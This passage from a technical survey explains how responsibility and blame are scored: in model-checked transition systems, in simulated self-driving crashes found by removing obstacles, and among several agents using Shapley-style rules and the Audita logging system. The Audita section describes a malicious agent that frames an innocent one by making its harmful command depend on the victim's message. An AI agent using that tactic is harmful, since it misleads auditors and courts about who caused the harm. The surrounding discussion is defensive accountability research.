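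When a pessimistic score is too hard to compute exactly, a program can estimate it by sampling the same number of coalitions of each size. Baier and colleagues drew about 1.3 million samples in one second for the 54-state Dresden model, and the estimates had a standard deviation of 0.0009. For a 1,280-state model of generals who must decide independently whether to attack, the standard deviation was still 0.01 after a minute. Scores that add up to 1 over 1,280 states average less than 0.001, so an error of 0.01 can hide most of them. If the estimates consistently add up to much less than 1, the program has missed too many coalitions.

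### Finding the responsible states by refinement

In many large models, only a few states have any responsibility. *Backward Responsibility in Transition Systems Beyond Safety* presents an algorithm that finds them without trying every coalition of single states:

1. Put all the states into one block.
2. Treat each block as a single player, and find the blocks that make the difference to some coalition of blocks.
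3. If all of these blocks contain only one state, stop. Those states are exactly the responsible ones.
4. Otherwise, split one of the larger ones and return to step 2.

The algorithm can't rule out a state just because its block scores 0. Suppose switches 1 and 2 in the railway form a block under the pessimistic assumption. That block succeeds alone, so switch 3 adds nothing and its score falls from 1/6 to 0. A block's score can also differ from the sum of its members' individual scores. If switches 1 and 3 form a block instead, the block scores 1/2, although the two switches individually score a total of 1/3.

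Stopping at step 3 is safe because a state in a block that never makes a difference cannot be responsible. If such a state s were responsible, some coalition C would fail without s and succeed with it. If we enlarge C and s to whole blocks, the coalition still succeeds. By definition, it also succeeds after we remove every block that never makes a difference, including the block of s. The remaining blocks are all single states from C, so C succeeds without s, which is a contradiction.

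The algorithm's speed depends on which state it splits off. When control of a block changes the outcome, it turns some states from lost to won. The *frontier* method splits off a state in the block that changes in this way and has an arrow to a state that does not. For safety and reachability specifications, at least one such state is always responsible. In a worked example with 11 states, four splits isolated the four responsible ones, so the final computation considered 16 coalitions instead of 2,048.

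The researchers tested nine models with a 60-second limit. The table gives results for six of them, starting from a single block. The players are the states or groups that remain after a quick check removes those that obviously can't matter.

| Model | States | Players | Responsible players | Without refinement | With refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dining philosophers | 36 | 22 | 22 | 0.7 s | 0.9 s |
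| Generals | 60 | 38 | 20 | over 60 s | 1.0 s |
| Railway station | 84 | 27 | 24 | 26 s | 7.7 s |
| Medical laboratory | 1,715,201 | 53 | 2 | over 60 s | 23 s |
| "Clouds" (reachability) | 999,002 | 332,999 | 1 | over 60 s | 1.7 s |
| "Complex clouds" (Büchi) | 999,999 | 857,136 | 4 | over 60 s | 3.0 s |

Refinement can't help with the dining philosophers, a standard puzzle about processes that share resources, because every player is responsible. The two cloud models are artificial and have almost no responsible states, so they favour the method. When the algorithm split off a random state instead of one on the frontier, it timed out on all nine models. But frontier states can also be poor choices. In a 101-state model with one responsible state, the algorithm timed out when it started from one block but finished in 13 milliseconds when it started from five.

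### Grouping states into modules or actions

An engineer would rarely want a separate score for each of a million states. Grouping the states gives scores for familiar parts of the system and saves time, since the running time grows exponentially with the number of groups but only linearly with the number of states. For example, Baier and colleagues could not adequately sample a file-transfer protocol with 5,192 states in a minute. They then sorted the states into 64 groups by the piece of the file in transit, and one second of sampling gave a standard deviation of 0.0006.

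*Responsibility in Actor-Based Systems* derives groups from a program's text in three ways:

- **By value.** States in which chosen variables have the same values form a group, as with the hours of the drive to Västerås.
- **By module.** In many states, more than one module could act next, so the state belongs to none of them. The method therefore adds a scheduler that first chooses which module acts. Each module then owns the states in which it is active, and the scheduler gets a score of its own. Actions that several modules perform together also get their own scores.
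- **By action.** The method breaks each state into a series of decisions about whether to enable each action. If the system takes none of the enabled actions, an opponent chooses freely among all of them. An action scores above 0 only if enabling it can make the difference, so the only action available in a state earns nothing there.

Module scores depend heavily on how the model is written. In the original model of the dining philosophers, the scheduler has all the responsibility because picking up a fork is a joint action of a philosopher and the fork, so the scheduler decides which fork the philosopher gets. In a second version, each philosopher privately chooses a fork before picking it up. The scheduler's share falls to 0.5, and the modules receive the other half. The same change to a model of three generals reduces the scheduler's share from 1 to 0.08. A score of 1 for the scheduler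 is therefore a reason to check which choices the model gives to the scheduler and which to the modules before blaming the scheduling.

Value groups can also point to the wrong component at first. In another run of the file-transfer protocol, the sender repeatedly failed to transmit the first piece and gave up. Grouping by the sender's location gave a responsibility of 2/3 to the location where it waits for an acknowledgement, even though the sender has no choice there. Baier and colleagues then grouped the states by the locations of both the sender and the channel. All the responsible groups now represented the start of a transmission in the channel, which is where the channel can lose a message.

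All these scores assume that one player directs the whole coalition and sees the system's complete state. Separate agents often know less, and *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) includes what they know in its definition of backward responsibility.

### A faulty centrifuge

The medical laboratory in the table combines module groups with refinement. Ten centrifuges test samples for an infection. A clean sample soaks into a test strip at 0 or 1 centimetre per minute and an infected one at 2 or 3. After three minutes, a centrifuge reports an infection if the sample has advanced at least 4 centimetres. The specification requires the laboratory to process every sample eventually and to report the correct numbers of clean and infected ones.

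A model checker found a violation in which the laboratory reported too many clean samples. The model has hundreds of lines of source code and a total of 53 modules and joint actions. A program that tries every coalition can handle only about 30, but with refinement the computation took less than 30 seconds. The scheduler and centrifuge 5 each scored 1/2, and everything else scored 0.

The code for centrifuge 5 mistakenly tested whether the elapsed time was at most three minutes, rather than exactly three, so the centrifuge could stop early. After one minute, an infected sample has advanced only 2 or 3 centimetres, and the centrifuge reports it as clean. The scheduler shares the responsibility because it could have kept all samples away from centrifuge 5.

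The scores led directly to the faulty module, but this was an easy case. The centrifuges were all supposed to do the same thing, so comparing their code would probably have revealed the difference just as quickly. A harder test would use a fault that arises from the interaction of several modules.

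## Explaining failures of systems that can only be simulated

Unlike the faulty centrifuge, a car driven by a neural network has no useful source code to read or model to search. The network converts sensor readings into steering and acceleration through learned weights, and nobody can tell from the weights why the car hit an obstacle. But if the crash happened in a simulator, an analyst can remove an obstacle and rerun the simulation. Elimelech and colleagues derived responsibility scores from such reruns in June 2026, and two studies extended their method in October.

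### The scene as the input

A counterfactual test needs an input that the analyst can change. The stream of sensor readings looks like the obvious candidate, but nobody can set it freely, because what the car's laser scanner (lidar) records depends on where the car has driven. Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues (2024), in *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments*, therefore treat the whole scene as the input. In their main example, a car drives along a track with circular obstacles, and the specification is

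eventually (the car is in the end zone) AND always NOT (the car touches an obstacle) AND always NOT (the car touches the track's shoulder).

A well-trained network rarely violates this, so they also had to search for failing scenes. Their search adds and removes obstacles step by step and reruns the drive only from the moment the lidar first detects a change. The later studies count complete runs, but they could save time in the same way, since removing an obstacle can't affect the drive before the lidar would have detected it.

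The causal model of Elimelech and colleagues has one variable per obstacle, which is 1 if the obstacle is present and 0 if the analyst has removed it. The track stays fixed. The outcome f is 1 if the car has the same crash as in the original run. As in the plant, the inputs don't affect one another, but f has no known formula, so finding each value requires a simulation.

### What counts as the same crash

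If f were 1 for any crash, removing an obstacle would seem to make no difference whenever the car hit another one instead. Comparing complete trajectories would make almost every obstacle critical, because almost any removal shifts the car's path slightly.

Elimelech and colleagues instead group crashes by the obstacle the car hits, but they leave the choice of grouping to the user's judgement. They count a slow, glancing contact and a head-on collision with the same obstacle as the same crash, so an analyst who cares about impact speed would need finer groups.

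Only obstacles that the lidar detected during the failing run can be part of an explanation. Without this rule, an obstacle could be assigned responsibility for a crash it didn't affect. Suppose that removing obstacle 1 sends the car along a different route past obstacle 7, which steers it back into the original crash. Removing both obstacles prevents the crash, so obstacle 7 would score 1/2, even though the car in the failing run crashed before the lidar could detect obstacle 7. The same flaw gave the plant's agreeing channels a score of 1/3. A model with variables for each stage of the drive would also avoid this flaw, but it would take much more computation.

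The undetected obstacles stay in the scene during the reruns. After a removal, the car may get further than before and reach these obstacles, which can then change the outcome.

### Estimating responsibility from random removals

In this model, an obstacle's degree of responsibility is 1/s, where s is the size of the smallest minimal set of removals that contains the obstacle and prevents the crash. The same relation held for the minimal repairs of a model checker's counterexample. Since finding s exactly can take a run for every set of obstacles, Elimelech and colleagues estimate it:

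1. List the obstacles that the lidar detected in the failing run.
2. Draw m random sets of these obstacles. For each set, remove its members from the original scene and run the car.
3. Keep the sets whose removal prevents the same crash.
4. Discard every kept set that contains a smaller kept set.
5. Give each obstacle 1/s, where s is now the size of the smallest remaining set that contains it. An obstacle in no remaining set scores 0.

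The estimate can be too low or too high. Suppose that removing obstacles 1 and 3 together prevents the crash, removing either alone does not, and obstacle 2 is irrelevant. If the sample includes {1, 2, 3} but not {1, 3}, step 4 has nothing to compare it with. Obstacles 1 and 3 then score 1/3 instead of 1/2, and obstacle 2 scores 1/3 instead of 0. Once the sample includes {1, 3}, all three scores are correct.

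The program can easily miss such a pair. Suppose the car detected 15 obstacles and the program removes each with probability 2/15, the best choice for finding pairs. It has a 24% chance of drawing exactly {1, 3} in 100 attempts and a 43% chance in 200. The error bound for sampled influence doesn't help here, because the score depends on the best set in the sample, not on an average.

Elimelech and colleagues use these scores only to speed up the search for a *sufficient explanation*, a minimal set of obstacles that reproduces the crash without the others. The program keeps only the highest-scoring obstacle, then the top two, and so on until the same crash recurs. An optional last step tries every subset of this group and returns the smallest one that still reproduces the crash. The search always succeeds because the group can grow to include every obstacle, so badly estimated scores can only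 slow the search or enlarge its result.

### What it cost to explain 32 crashes

The test used LiteRacer, a simple simulator with a ready-made neural controller. Elimelech and colleagues generated eight crashes for each of four obstacle counts. The table gives the median number of simulation runs, including those in the minimisation step.

| Obstacles | Explanation size | Exhaustive search | Guided, 100 samples | Guided, 200 samples | Guided, 300 samples |
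|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 64 | 137 | 237 | 337 |
| 9 | 2.5 | 192 | 177 | 342 | 442 |
| 12 | 3 | 1,024 | 621 | 335 | 435 |
| 15 | 3 | 1,152 | 1,261 | 399 | 435 |

The guided search found explanations of the same median size as the exhaustive search in every group. With 15 obstacles and 200 samples, it took about a third as many runs. With 6 obstacles, it was wasteful because only 64 different scenes exist, so a sample of 200 has to repeat many of them.

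When there were 15 obstacles, using 100 samples took more runs in total than using 200. Using fewer samples produced a worse ranking of the obstacles, so the program had to keep a median of 9.5 of them before the crash recurred, compared with 7.5 for 200 samples. The minimisation step then tries all the subsets of that group, and their number doubles with each extra obstacle. Skipping this step reduces the total to 207 runs with 200 samples, but the median explanation then has 7.5 obstacles instead of 3.

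The exhaustive search took far fewer than the 32,768 runs that 15 obstacles would require, because the cars crashed before detecting them all. It needs one run for every subset of the detected obstacles, so the number of runs for each crash is a power of two. The median of 1,152 runs over eight crashes must be the average of 256 and 2,048, which correspond to 8 and 11 detected obstacles.

The comparison also favors the guided method, because the exhaustive search tried every set instead of stopping at the first success. A search that tried smaller sets first would need at most 232 runs to find an explanation consisting of three of the 11 detected obstacles, fewer than 399.

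### Reproducing a crash and avoiding it

A sufficient explanation doesn't tell an engineer how to prevent the crash. Yaacov and colleagues show this with the earlier example, in which the car hits obstacle 6. Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 reproduce the crash by themselves, and so do obstacles 1, 5 and 6. Removing only obstacle 3 therefore leaves a sufficient set in place. Removing obstacles 1 and 3 together prevents the crash, even though those two obstacles can't cause it by themselves.

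They call {1, 3} a *necessary explanation*, meaning a minimal set of obstacles whose removal from the original scene prevents the same crash. Despite the name, its members don't have to be necessary individually.

| | Sufficient explanation | Necessary explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Empty track | Original scene |
| Change | Put obstacles back until the crash recurs | Remove obstacles until the crash disappears |
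| In the example | {3, 5, 6} or {1, 5, 6} | {1, 3} |
| Use | Reproducing the failure, for instance to create more failing tests | Avoiding the failure |

The degree of responsibility is computed from necessary explanations, so Elimelech and colleagues were using scores from necessary sets to guide a search for sufficient ones. *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs* gives a practical reason for this. Crashes are rare, so a few randomly chosen obstacles will seldom reproduce one, and most samples would reveal little about which sets are sufficient.

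Unlike the sufficient reasons for a model checker's counterexample, a sufficient explanation of a crash doesn't guarantee the crash or determine its repairs. It has been tested only once, with all the other obstacles absent, and adding one back may change the car's path enough to avoid the crash. In the paper on continuous inputs, for example, obstacles 7, 8 and 9 reproduce a crash by themselves, but removing only obstacle 0 from the full scene prevents it, even though 7, 8 and 9 remain. An engineer who keeps a sufficient set and varies the rest of the scene should expect many failures, but must run each new scene to be sure.

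To find a necessary explanation, Yaacov and colleagues use the same estimates in reverse order. The program removes the obstacle with the highest score, then the two highest, and so on until the crash disappears. It then looks for a smaller set among those it removed. The obstacle that the car hit stays in place, so the method works only if the car can avoid it on an otherwise empty track.

They tested the method on 1,500 crashes from 15 tracks, 12 in LiteRacer and three in MetaDrive, a more realistic simulator. Each scene had 15 to 19 obstacles, and the car detected all of them. This time, the exhaustive search tried small sets first and stopped at the first success. The guided search still needed fewer runs in all 75 combinations of track and number of obstacles, but the reduction ranged from 78% to 5%. With 19 obstacles, it took 171 runs instead of 386 on a short, wide, winding track in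 LiteRacer, but 324 instead of 340 on MetaDrive's curve, which would hardly justify the extra programming.

### Comparison with earlier methods

Engineers may want a repaired scene as well as a list of obstacles. Yaacov and colleagues use a third of their simulation runs to find necessary explanations. They use the rest to randomly move the obstacles in one of these explanations, and they return the closest scene that avoids the crash.

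They compared this with random search over the whole scene and with DeCaF, a method designed for models of control systems. *Towards Counterfactual Explanation and Assertion Inference for CPS Debugging* (Ghazal, Yusuf and Gaaloul, 2026) introduced DeCaF, which trains a simple model to predict whether an input will pass, then uses it to look for a passing input close to the failing one. In one of the paper's examples, an engine exceeds 4,750 revolutions per minute, and changing the throttle in two time intervals and the brake in one keeps it below the limit. In the paper's tests on three systems, the best version of DeCaF repaired an average of 82% of failing inputs.

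| Measure | Necessary explanations | DeCaF | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes avoided, MetaDrive straight track, 200 runs | 80% | 36% | 44% |
| Crashes avoided, MetaDrive curve, 200 runs | 89% | 68% | 80% |
| Average distance from the original scene, short narrow winding track, 19 obstacles, 400 runs | 0.42 | 0.67 | 1.03 |
| Average time in minutes, same track and runs | 8 | 15 | 8 |

In LiteRacer, random search also avoided every crash, so avoiding crashes is weak evidence for a method, and the distance from the original scene is more informative. With 400 runs, the scenes from necessary explanations were on average closest to the original in 74 of the 75 combinations, counting only the crashes that all three methods avoided. They were closer than those from random search because moving two relevant obstacles changes a scene less than moving many. The result against DeCaF is less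 general, because DeCaF was built for signals that vary over time, and a track with fixed obstacles has none.

"Avoided" here means only that the car no longer has the original crash, so a scene in which it misses obstacle 6 and hits obstacle 9 counts as a success. Ghazal and colleagues, by contrast, count a repair only if the system then meets its requirement. Checking only for the original crash is right for explaining what happened, but anyone who wants a repair should also check the repaired scene against the full specification.

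### Moving obstacles instead of removing them

Removal treats every change to an obstacle as equally large. An obstacle that would have been harmless a few centimetres to the left gets the same score as one the analyst would have to move across the track. In the scene with obstacles 7, 8 and 9, removing any one of five obstacles prevents the crash, so all five have a degree of responsibility of 1.

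*Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs* replaces the on/off variables with each obstacle's position. It defines the *distance-weighted degree of responsibility* of an obstacle as

1/(1 + d),

where d is the distance between the original scene and the closest one that avoids the crash by changing a minimal set containing that obstacle. "Minimal" now means that changing only some members of the set can't avoid the crash at a smaller distance. With ordinary straight-line distance and 200 samples, the five obstacles get these scores:

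| Obstacle | Score with removal | Distance-weighted score | Distance d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.38 | 1.63 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.36 | 1.78 |

The three obstacles in the sufficient explanation now come first. Obstacle 8 only needs to move slightly, and knowing this also helps when looking for a repair.

The distance-weighted score can't be read as a count of obstacles. An ordinary score of 1/2 means that one other obstacle had to change too, whereas a distance-weighted score of 1/2 means that d is 1, which depends on the units of distance. Rescaling all distances changes the scores but keeps their order, so the ranking is more meaningful than the values. The paper presents the ordinary degree of responsibility as the special case in which d counts the changed obstacles. That isn't quite right, because an obstacle that is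 critical by itself would then score 1/2 rather than 1. The two scores agree if d counts only the *other* obstacles that change.

The estimation method moves random groups of obstacles by random amounts, then checks the resulting scenes from closest to most distant. When a scene avoids the crash, each obstacle that moved gets credit for that distance, unless an earlier successful scene moved only some of the same obstacles. This creates a new source of error, because obstacle 2 gets nearly full credit if it happens to shift slightly in the same sample as obstacle 8. It keeps that credit even if moving obstacle 8 alone avoids the crash in a later sample. The removal method would have withdrawn the credit at step 4.

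Even so, in a test on another 1,500 crashes with 10 to 14 obstacles, the distance-weighted ranking led to a sufficient explanation in fewer runs than the removal ranking across the tracks. A second test computed every sufficient explanation of each crash and scored, from 0 to 1, how early in the ranking each explanation's members had all appeared. Switching from the removal ranking to the distance-weighted one raised the average score from 0.16 to 0.33 in LiteRacer and from 0.25 to 0.37 in MetaDrive. The distance-weighted ranking was better in 74 of 75 combinations and tied in the other.

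A random order would score about 1/(s+1) if every explanation had s obstacles, or 0.25 for explanations of three. The removal ranking in LiteRacer was therefore no better than chance unless explanations typically had five or more obstacles. This result suggests that the ordinary score is a poor guide to sufficient sets, but it doesn't count against using the score for necessary ones.

### When the same scene gives different results

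All three studies assume that the scene alone determines the outcome, so that one run shows whether a removal prevents the crash. In many simulators, however, the same scene can produce different outcomes. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (Valle, Ali and Arrieta, 2026) lists rounding errors, the timing of parallel processes and communication delays among the reasons, and cites measurements in which up to 74% of the tests in some driving configurations gave different results when repeated.

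If a car crashes in half of the runs of an unchanged scene, removing an irrelevant obstacle will appear to prevent the crash half of the time, and a single such run gives that obstacle a score of 1. Taking more samples makes this worse, because each obstacle keeps its best score. Repeating each run ten times would help, since an irrelevant removal would avoid the crash every time in only one of 1,024 attempts. But with 200 samples, that takes 2,000 runs, more than exhaustive search took in most of the experiments above.

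Valle and colleagues reduce the number of repeated runs needed for *delta debugging*, a standard method that shrinks a failing test until removing any single part would make the failure disappear. Their program tries out reductions quickly and repeats runs only to confirm one. On a lift controller and a small mobile robot, the shortened tests often reproduced the failure more reliably than the originals. A sufficient explanation may also make failures more reproducible, since it too removes parts of the scene that could divert the system, but nobody has tested this for the crashes.

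### Real cars and moving traffic

None of the three studies used a real vehicle. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) compared a small physical car with its simulated copy on the same track with the same obstacles. On the harder layout, when a neural network steered directly from camera images, the car left the track in all five simulated runs but in none of the five real ones. A second driving system, which located obstacles with lidar and then planned a path, failed in four of eight real runs and none of the eight simulated ones.

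Both mismatches matter for responsibility scores. Scores for the first system would explain a failure that the real car doesn't have. For the second, the analyst would have no failure to explain, because the simulated car completes the track. When Lambertenghi and colleagues gave the second system the exact positions of the obstacles, it succeeded in every real run, so its failures came from errors in detecting the obstacles. An analyst can't assign a score to those errors using a model whose only inputs are obstacles.

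A promising compromise is to drive the real car and insert simulated obstacles into its sensor data. In the same experiments, this reproduced the real failure rates of both systems (none of five runs for one and four of eight for the other). It would also let an analyst remove an obstacle without changing the physical track, though each rerun would take as long as a real drive. The four failures in eight identical runs also show that tests on real cars need repeating as much as simulations do. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) treats this randomness between identical runs as a separate problem from the difference between simulation and reality, so a more realistic simulator wouldn't necessarily solve it.

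The obstacles in all three studies are also stationary. Researchers have applied similar tests to traffic, but mostly to one road user at a time. *Attention Is Not Relevance* (2026), for example, removes each object in turn from scenes in CARLA, a detailed driving simulator, and measures how the car's driving changes. *Self-Supervised Relevance Modelling in Autonomous Driving via Counterfactual Analysis* (2026) describes a case that this test would miss, in which two vehicles each block a left turn, so removing only one changes nothing. The paper avoids the problem by using an empty intersection as its reference. The degree of responsibility also handles this case, giving each vehicle 1/2.

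Vehicles that react to one another are harder to handle. An analyst can remove one obstacle from a track without moving the others. But if the analyst removes a braking car, the driver behind it would not slow down, and every later position in the scene may change. The on/off model has no equations relating its inputs, so it can't represent that reaction.

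## Attributing a failure among several agents

When drivers, robots or software agents react to one another, an analyst who deletes one action must also decide what happens to the reactions. Suppose a driver swerves into a van because the car ahead braked hard. If the analyst deletes the braking but keeps the swerve, the crash still happens, so the braking seems irrelevant. If the analyst instead keeps the driver's habit of swerving when the car ahead brakes hard, deleting the braking also removes the swerve and prevents the crash.

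Such a habit is a *policy*, a rule that gives an agent's action, or a probability for each action, in every situation. In a structural model, a policy is the equation for the agent's action. The analyst can therefore use an ordinary intervention to change one action and let the others follow from their policies, and can still hold a particular reaction at its actual value as a contingency. It is harder to decide whether the other agents could also have adopted different policies, and whether they would have used them to help.

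### Two vehicles at a snowy junction

*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* assumes that they would have helped. In its main example, two self-driving vehicles approach a junction in snow and collide if neither stops. A vehicle that brakes may still fail to stop, with probability 0.2 for vehicle 1 and 0.6 for vehicle 2. In the case being explained, neither vehicle braked, so the crash was certain.

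For each set of vehicles, the method keeps the actual strategies of that set and lets all the others do whatever makes a crash least likely:

| Vehicles that keep not braking | Crash probability |
|---|---|
| both | 1 |
| only vehicle 1 | 0.6 |
| only vehicle 2 | 0.2 |
| neither | 0.12 |

A vehicle's counterfactual contribution is how much the crash probability rises when it keeps its actual strategy. Vehicle 1's failure to brake raises the probability from 0.12 to 0.6 if vehicle 2 brakes, and from 0.2 to 1 if vehicle 2 doesn't. The Shapley value averages each vehicle's two rises, which gives 0.64 for vehicle 1 and 0.24 for vehicle 2. Vehicle 1 has the better grip, so its failure to brake made more difference.

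The scores add up to 0.88, because a risk of 0.12 would have remained whatever the vehicles did. The paper uses the Shapley value mainly because it divides exactly this avoidable part of the risk among the agents. It also gives agents with identical contributions the same score, and an agent that makes no difference a score of 0.

Broadening an outcome can lower an agent's score, although the paper also states that this never happens as long as the outcome is avoidable. Suppose a single driver is certain to crash unless she brakes, and braking prevents the crash but leaves a 90% chance of a near miss. If she doesn't brake, she scores 1 for the crash but only 0.1 for "crash or near miss", because braking would have reduced the risk of that broader outcome only from 100% to 90%.

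The scores depend only on the strategies and the probabilities, not on the outcome. If both vehicles brake and still slide into each other, both score 0. A driver who takes a risk gets the same score whether or not it ends in a crash, so the scores are better suited to judging decisions than to explaining a single accident.

A model checker could verify statements about these scores, such as "under these strategies, vehicle 1's responsibility for a crash within two steps is at most 0.3". The paper proves that the check needs only polynomial memory, although its algorithm goes through every coalition of agents. For specifications about reaching or avoiding certain states, it also shows how to compute strategies where no agent would gain by deviating alone, if each agent's reward is reduced by a penalty for its own responsibility. The paper reports no implementation, so it is unknown how many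 agents the method can handle in practice.

### Blame for failing to coordinate

In the junction example, any set of vehicles can freely change its strategies together. Friedenberg and Halpern (2019) drop that assumption in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*. In their example, 100 fishermen live by a lake, and all the fish will die if at least 10 fishermen overfish. Each overfishes because he expects at least 10 others to do so. Since none believes that he could save the fish alone, each has an individual blameworthiness close to 0, although the group is clearly to blame.

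They therefore score the group first. They compare what happened with each situation that the group could have brought about by coordinating, for example by paying for sensors that monitor every catch. The group's blameworthiness is the highest value of

(reduction in the probability of the outcome) × (N − extra cost) / N,

where N determines how much costs count. If the fishermen share no language, coordination is very expensive and the group's blameworthiness is close to 0. If all 100 could have coordinated easily and saved the fish for certain, it is close to 1. The degree of responsibility ignores this difference. It is 1/91 for each fisherman in both cases, because 90 others would have to stop before he became critical.

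Friedenberg and Halpern set three conditions for dividing the group's blameworthiness among its members. The members' scores must add up to the group's, renaming the members must not change any score, and a member who contributes more to every possible subgroup must not score lower. Only the Shapley value satisfies all three conditions.

Their second example is a committee of seven that needs four votes to pass a bill. Member 1 votes no and the bill fails. She believed each of the others had a 60% chance of voting yes. She also believed that any n members could raise everyone's chance by 5n percentage points through social pressure, at a cost of 100n. The table shows how the scores depend on her beliefs, costs and vote.

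| Case | Whole group | Member 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Switching her own vote costs 2,000 | 0.390 | 0.073 |
| Switching costs only 500 | 0.390 | 0.120 |
| Switching costs 2,000, and pressure adds only 3n points | 0.317 | 0.079 |
| As in the first row, but she voted yes | 0.157 | 0.022 |

In the first row, pressure from all seven would have raised the bill's chance of passing by 0.453, and the cost of that pressure reduces the group's blameworthiness to 0.390. Weaker pressure lowers the group's score but slightly raises hers, because her vote then matters more. Even if she votes yes, she still has a small score because she could have pressured the others.

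The members' scores add up to the group's only if the analyst calculates all of them from the same beliefs and costs. Those costs are the method's weak point. Friedenberg and Halpern concede that it may be impossible to model every way a group might coordinate, so the analyst has to supply the costs directly. Their definition also allows only one action per agent, so it doesn't cover agents that respond to each other over several steps.

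### When full allocation penalises improvement

Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, consider decisions made over many steps. They measure how far a team's expected return falls short of the best achievable, then divide this loss among the agents. For each set of agents, they calculate how much the team's expected return would have risen if that set had switched to its best policies while the other agents kept theirs.

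If the return at the junction is the probability of avoiding a crash, vehicle 1 could have gained 0.8 alone, vehicle 2 0.4 alone, and both together 0.88. The Shapley values are again 0.64 for vehicle 1 and 0.24 for vehicle 2. The two methods agree because one measures what a vehicle adds to those that change and the other measures what it adds to those that don't, and the Shapley value weights these two kinds of coalition equally.

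A simpler rule blames each agent for what it could have gained alone. At the junction this gives 0.8 and 0.4, a total of 1.2, which *over-blames* the vehicles as a group because only 0.88 was avoidable. The rule's advantage is that an agent never receives more blame after switching to a better policy while the others keep theirs. Triantafyllou and colleagues call this property *performance monotonicity* and consider it essential for giving agents an incentive to improve.

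They prove that no rule can satisfy performance monotonicity while also allocating the full loss, assigning equal blame to agents who contribute equally, and assigning no blame to agents who contribute nothing. The proof uses two agents who each choose 0, 1 or 2. The team earns 0.9 if anyone chooses 1. Otherwise it earns 2 if anyone chooses 2, and nothing if both choose 0.

1. Suppose both choose 0. The loss is 2, and either agent could have avoided all of it alone. Full allocation and equal treatment give each agent a blame of 1.
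2. Now agent 1 switches to 1, and the team earns 0.9. The loss falls to 1.1.
3. Agent 2 can no longer improve anything, because the team earns 0.9 whatever it does. It must receive no blame, so agent 1 receives all 1.1.
4. Agent 1 has improved the result, but its blame has risen from 1 to 1.1.

Agent 1's blame rises because its new choice leaves agent 2 unable to help. The same effect appeared in a simulation where one agent steered through a grid and a second could take a penalty to override it. The second agent did best when it had a correct model of the first, but the Shapley value did not give it the least blame in that case.

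As a compromise, Triantafyllou and colleagues propose *average participation*. For each non-empty set of agents, this rule divides the set's possible gain equally among the members who make a difference to at least one set, then averages the shares over all the sets. In the example, when agent 1 improves the result, its blame falls from 1 to 0.73. The rule never over-blames the team as a whole, but it guarantees performance monotonicity only while the same agents can make a difference.

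It also allocates very little blame when many agents have to change together. In another test, four agents with weights 1, 2, 3 and 4 all chose the wrong action, and the team needed a total weight of 1, 7, 9 or 10 on the right one. These figures, calculated from that set-up, show the total blame as a multiple of the avoidable loss:

| Fewest agents who must change | Shapley | Banzhaf | Gain alone | Average participation |
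|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.25 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.07 |

An insurer that has to divide up the entire loss needs the Shapley value, even though it sometimes penalises an improvement. For training or rewarding agents, average participation seems better, as long as the agents don't have to coordinate closely.

An investigator often has only an estimate of the agents' policies. In the experiments, Shapley values calculated from such an estimate typically assigned an agent too much blame. The investigator can prevent this by giving each agent the lowest blame score it would get under any plausible set of policies. However, as uncertainty about the policies grows, the total blame assigned shrinks, and agents have less incentive to behave well.

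### Audita: causation and duty as separate findings

All these rules judge agents only by consequences. Triantafyllou and colleagues illustrate the problem with two drivers who collide at an intersection. One ran a stop sign but could not have avoided the accident, while the other obeyed the law but would probably have avoided it by speeding. A rule based on consequences blames the second driver more.

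*Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) keeps the causal score but adds a separate check for broken duties. The system covers teams of language-model planners, robot controllers and human supervisors. Senders digitally sign every message, cite the earlier messages they are acting on and state the intended effect. Audita seals the messages in a log, so forged entries fail verification and deletions leave visible gaps. If a duty required a message that nobody sent, such as a supervisor's halt command, its absence also counts as an input.

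After a failure, the analysis has three stages:

1. **Production test.** A message remains a candidate only if its intended effect occurred and fed, through a chain of verified messages, into the state that violated the specification. Billy's rock would fail this test, since it never hit the bottle.
2. **Graded counterfactual test.** Audita searches for minimal sets of messages whose change would have prevented the violation, using the modified definition of a cause. If a set has c members and the test holds w other messages at their recorded values, each member scores 1/(c + w). An agent's score is the highest that any of its messages receives.
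3. **Certification.** Audita re-runs the incident with the set changed and the w messages frozen, while the remaining agents respond to what they now receive. It reports the cause only if the risk of the violation falls by at least a chosen margin.

In all of the paper's scenario families, removing a message never makes the violation more likely. The scenarios therefore leave out cases where stopping one harmful command prompts another agent to issue a different one.

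Like other degrees of responsibility, the scores are not shares of the harm. If a planner sends a dangerous command and two supervisors each fail to send a halt that would have stopped it, all three score 1, whereas the Shapley value would give each 1/3. Du and Chen present their scores as evidence for courts and insurers, who must still decide how to apportion liability.

The duty check matters because a malicious agent can make an innocent one a cause of harm. The malicious agent only has to follow the policy "if the victim sends its message, issue a harmful command; otherwise behave". The victim's message is then critical to the harm, and no log evidence can disprove this. Du and Chen staged such attacks in 600 incidents, and the victim's causal score rose to 1 every time. Audita never found the victim culpable, because culpability also requires a breach of duty by the accused agent. However,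 the verdict then depends on which duties are registered, and changing only the standard of duty reversed the finding of culpability in 69.8% of cases.

### How well Audita performed

Du and Chen tested Audita on two kinds of failure. In the first, a team of language-model agents solved school mathematics problems. The team had a planner, three solvers, an aggregator that combined the solvers' answers, and a verifier. In the second, called CulpaBench, simulated robots had accidents based on the structures of 42 real accident reports. The table shows the total difference between the reported scores and the true ones, so 0 is perfect.

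| Method | Mathematics team | CulpaBench average |
|---|---|---|
| Language model that reads the whole log | 0.589 | 0.303 |
| Changing one step at a time | 0.408 | 0.433 |
| Shapley value | 0.223 | 0.452 |
| Audita without duties | 0.408 | 0.367 |
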